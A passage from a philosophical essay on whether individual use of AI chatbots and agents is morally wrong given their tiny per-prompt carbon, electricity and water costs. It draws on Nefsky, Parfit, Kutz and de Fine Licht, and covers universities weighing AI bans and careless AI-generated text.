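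Suppose one of Green's trips causes the same emissions and gives the same pleasure as one of Lavish's Sunday drives. The two then have the same expected effect. If the chance of harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, Lavish may drive as much as she likes. If the chance of harm does outweigh the pleasure, Green acts wrongly every time she goes to the woods. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

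Nefsky also doubts that a single drive has a large chance of causing harm. Even if it pushes emissions over a dangerous threshold, other people's emissions would have done so a moment later. The economist and philosopher John Broome has replied that the weather is chaotic, so even a moment's difference could lead to a worse storm. Nefsky answers that it could just as easily lead to a milder one. The best case she can find for a real chance of harm is that world emissions might peak just as they reach a threshold, in which case each drive would have mattered.

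Nefsky proposes an obligation to keep one's emissions low enough over time. Lavish breaks this obligation and Green doesn't, even if no single drive is wrong. Nefsky doesn't settle how low is low enough, which is a large gap. Someone who judges acts by their expected effects can also reply that Green's drive is slightly wrong and that Lavish's life is much worse because it contains so many drives. Nefsky admits that her argument won't convince people already committed to that view.

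The dilemma is less awkward for chat than for driving. At the illustrative price of $100 a tonne, the carbon from a prompt does about 0.003 cents' worth of damage, so almost any useful answer is worth more. Judging prompts by their expected effects would permit both Lavish and Green to use them, without having to permit Lavish's way of life. An obligation to limit total emissions leads to much the same conclusion, since prompts make up so little of most people's totals, though Hausfather's use of agents would take up more of his allowance.

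Nefsky also objects with a case in which a thousand torturers hurt one victim and each gets a back massage for taking part. Each adds so little pain that the massage seems to outweigh it. Chappell replies that this depends on how long the pain lasts, because even a slight pain is serious if it goes on for decades. If the massages together really do outweigh the agony, he thinks the case raises a different problem, which is whether many small pleasures can justify one person's suffering. AI raises a similar problem. A billion people may each get a little convenience while a few thousand live near gas turbines like those xAI ran in Memphis, and a small average harm per prompt doesn't show that this is fair.

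### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky answers the puzzle by rejecting its second step. She thinks an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a voter who knows her vote almost certainly won't decide the election but still sees it as real progress towards her candidate's victory, and Nefsky believes this voter has understood something important.

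Nefsky's main example also comes from Parfit. Ten thousand men lie terribly thirsty in a desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water to pour into a shared cart. One pint gives each man only one more drop, which he won't notice. Nefsky argues that adding a pint still helps as long as it is uncertain whether enough people will contribute. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, contrasts this with a version in which a perfectly reliable machine will fill the rest of the cart whatever anyone does. The men's relief then no longer depends on the pints, so there is much less reason to give one, and perhaps none.

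Nefsky's account explains why it can be reasonable to join an effort that may still succeed or fail. But it leaves open how strong the reason is, so we can't weigh it against the usefulness of a prompt. In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that there is such a reason. He argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one she identifies.

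Parfit's later view avoids the difficulty. The extra drop each man gets relieves his thirst very slightly, and ten thousand of these slight benefits are together worth as much as one person's pint. If the cart is already full, an extra pint would spill over the side, so nobody has a reason to add it.

### Taking part in something harmful

Perhaps a person shouldn't take part in a harmful practice even if her own part changes nothing. Christopher Kutz has developed this idea of complicity most fully. He argues that people act together when each intends to do a part in a shared project, and that each then shares responsibility for the results. If two friends have a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks, the one who fetched the drinks also owes the gardener an apology, although he did nothing wrong.

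Nefsky points out that this account fits planned harms much better than pollution. Drivers don't intend to contribute to a joint project of warming the planet, and people asking a chatbot for recipes aren't doing anything together. One could instead say that people who stop using chatbots are taking part in a joint project of reducing harm. But this won't satisfy someone who wonders whether stopping would achieve anything, because she is asking how her part would help.

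Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren have proposed a simpler test, under which anyone who adds to the quantity that causes the harm is taking part. Nefsky answers with an example in which two starving hikers with no money need food from a vending machine that sells granola bars at $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another puts in $10, which together buy three bars. A third has only a quarter. Adding it would make him a participant under the test, but it wouldn't buy any more food, and Nefsky sees no moral reason for him to add it.

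The argument from complicity is more convincing when a user objects to how a particular company behaves. Someone who thinks xAI wronged its neighbours in Memphis may not want to be its customer, whatever effect her leaving has. Budolfson argues that a single purchase doesn't benefit a factory farm, because it changes the farm's revenue no more than it changes the number of chickens. That is harder to believe of a monthly subscription, which the user pays directly to the company. But complicity of this kind is a reason to choose a different company, and it would apply equally if chatbots used no electricity.

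### "What if everyone did that?"

People often test an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. This test is related to Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow.

By this test, chatting with a language model seems permissible, but using programming agents as heavily as Hausfather did for eight weeks seems wrong. If everyone on Earth sent five messages a day at 1.7 Wh each, a high estimate of the average, they would use less than a thousandth of the world's electricity. If everyone used agents as heavily as Hausfather did, they would use around 9,000 TWh a year, more than a quarter of the world's electricity.

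But the test forbids too much. Hedden notes that everyone would starve if nobody produced food, yet most people do nothing wrong by not farming, because they know that others will. Likewise, eight billion people aren't going to spend their days running programming agents. If we instead imagine every programmer with similar work doing the same, the total is far smaller, and the test gives us no way to choose which group to imagine.

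Ignoring what others will do can also be dangerous. Parfit discusses a case in which two people get the best result if both do B, the second-best if both do A, and a bad one if they differ. Someone who does B because it would be best for both makes things worse if the other does A. Asking what would happen if everyone did something is a good way to notice a harm that is easy to overlook, but it can't replace estimating what one's own act is likely to do.

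### Pointless emissions

In his 2005 article *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines driving a gas-guzzling SUV on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He considers a long list of moral principles and finds none that makes the drive wrong. He thinks people should focus on getting governments to act. Masley makes a similar argument about prompts.

Sinnott-Armstrong's critics reply that the drive in his example has almost nothing to justify it. If there is any moral reason against it, whether because it might do harm, uses more than a fair share or shows a lack of care, then a little fun doesn't seem enough to outweigh that reason. The drive would then be wrong even if producing the same emissions on the way to hospital weren't. In a later article, Sinnott-Armstrong and Ewan Kingston allow that there may be some moral reason to stay at home and that doing so may be morally better, but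 they deny that this makes it a duty.

In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* (2025), 45 of 210 responses mentioned ethical concerns, many of them about the environment. One scientist wrote that the environmental and social impacts weren't "worth the small amount of time they would save me". Weighing the harm against the time saved is the right comparison, but counting only carbon, the time saved is worth more. At $15 an hour, a minute saved is worth 25 cents, about as much as the carbon damage from 9,000 chat prompts.

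A pointless prompt has no such benefit. Sending one to a chatbot may be a minor fault, but it is hardly worth policing, because checking whether each prompt is worthwhile costs more than it saves. At $15 an hour, one second of thought is worth about 150 times the carbon damage from a chat prompt. A second's thought is reasonable before sending an agent a prompt that uses 150 Wh, since that causes about half a cent's worth of damage. Settings that prevent waste without further attention, such as turning off automatic image generation, are easier to justify for everyone.

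### A university decides whether to ban AI

Karl de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, applies these arguments to a single university deciding whether to ban or heavily restrict students' use of generative AI. He finds that arguments based on making a difference are too weak to support a ban, and that arguments based on participation would rule out far too much.

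On the first point, he argues that companies train general-purpose models whether or not a particular university's students use them. Even allowing for small probabilities, he considers one university's contribution to climate change "effectively zero". He thinks a permissive policy could plausibly spread to other universities only from places as prominent as Harvard or MIT.

Estimating the contribution is better than calling it zero. Suppose a university has 30,000 students who each send ten chat prompts a day for a year. At Masley's figure, their 110 million prompts cause about 31 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what two Americans emit in a year. Leaving out training, as de Fine Licht would, reduces this to about 18 tonnes. At $100 a tonne, 31 tonnes does about $3,000 of damage, or ten cents per student. A university could easily decide that the tutoring is worth ten cents, so his conclusion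 holds for chat. It might not hold for a film school whose students generate video all day, but a school that followed a rule against rounding to zero would at least check.

De Fine Licht makes an exception for water, where he thinks students' use might make a difference, although a ban might only drive them to use chatbots in secret. It is hard to see why water should be different. A prompt uses water and electricity through the same servers, and even at Masley's 2 ml per prompt, the 30,000 students would use less in a year than one average American's water footprint. The effect of that water use depends mainly on where the data centre is, and a university's location is a poor guide to that.

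His second argument is a reductio, which rejects a principle because it leads to absurd results. Making computers also involves environmental damage and exploitation. If taking part in these is a strong enough reason to ban AI, it is also a strong enough reason to ban computers, and a university could barely function without them.

This argument works against anyone who thinks participation is always decisive. It doesn't work against someone who treats participation as one reason among others, who could keep computers because a university can't do without them and still drop a chatbot that students in a particular course hardly benefit from. It also doesn't affect Nefsky's obligation about totals, which a university could meet by cutting flights or heating without banning anything. De Fine Licht has shown that participation can't justify a general ban by itself, but not that it is irrelevant.

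He does think universities could achieve something together. AI companies want their graduates and their business, so a group of universities might get them to use cleaner power and treat workers better. But the same puzzle applies to the campaign, because one more university may seem to make no difference to it. Nefsky says the same of signing a petition or joining a protest. The appeal to expected effects is more promising here than for prompts, because a few dozen large universities might well be enough to change a company's policy. Each would then have a much better chance of making the difference than one user among a billion. Kahn (2023) argues that people who contribute to such harms have long-term duties to organise as well as short-term duties of restraint.

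### Text sent to somebody

The puzzle hardly arises when a person sends careless text to a named recipient. A letting agent who spends an hour correcting a chatbot's advertisement notices the hour, and she would not have lost it if the owner had checked the text, so the first step of the reasoning is false here. The ordinary idea that we shouldn't waste other people's time to save a little of our own is enough to explain what the owner did wrong, without a theory of groups, thresholds or imperceptible pain. *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026) is about the moral significance of withholding effort, a question that arises even if nobody else withholds it.

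Sending the text to more people doesn't bring the puzzle back as long as each of them loses a minute or two. The sender also isn't excused because a reader already has too much to read. If the forum moderator has time for only 50 of the day's 70 posts and picks them at random, an additional careless post has a 50 in 71 chance of being read in place of something better. The chance is so high because one person's attention for one evening is a small resource compared with the atmosphere.

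A web page that perhaps nobody will open is closer to a prompt. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of wasting two minutes of one reader's time, the expected loss is 1.2 seconds, which its author might reasonably call trivial. But for a site with 20,000 such pages, the expected loss is more than six and a half hours. The site's owner can't say that his share is too small to matter, because he published all of the pages.
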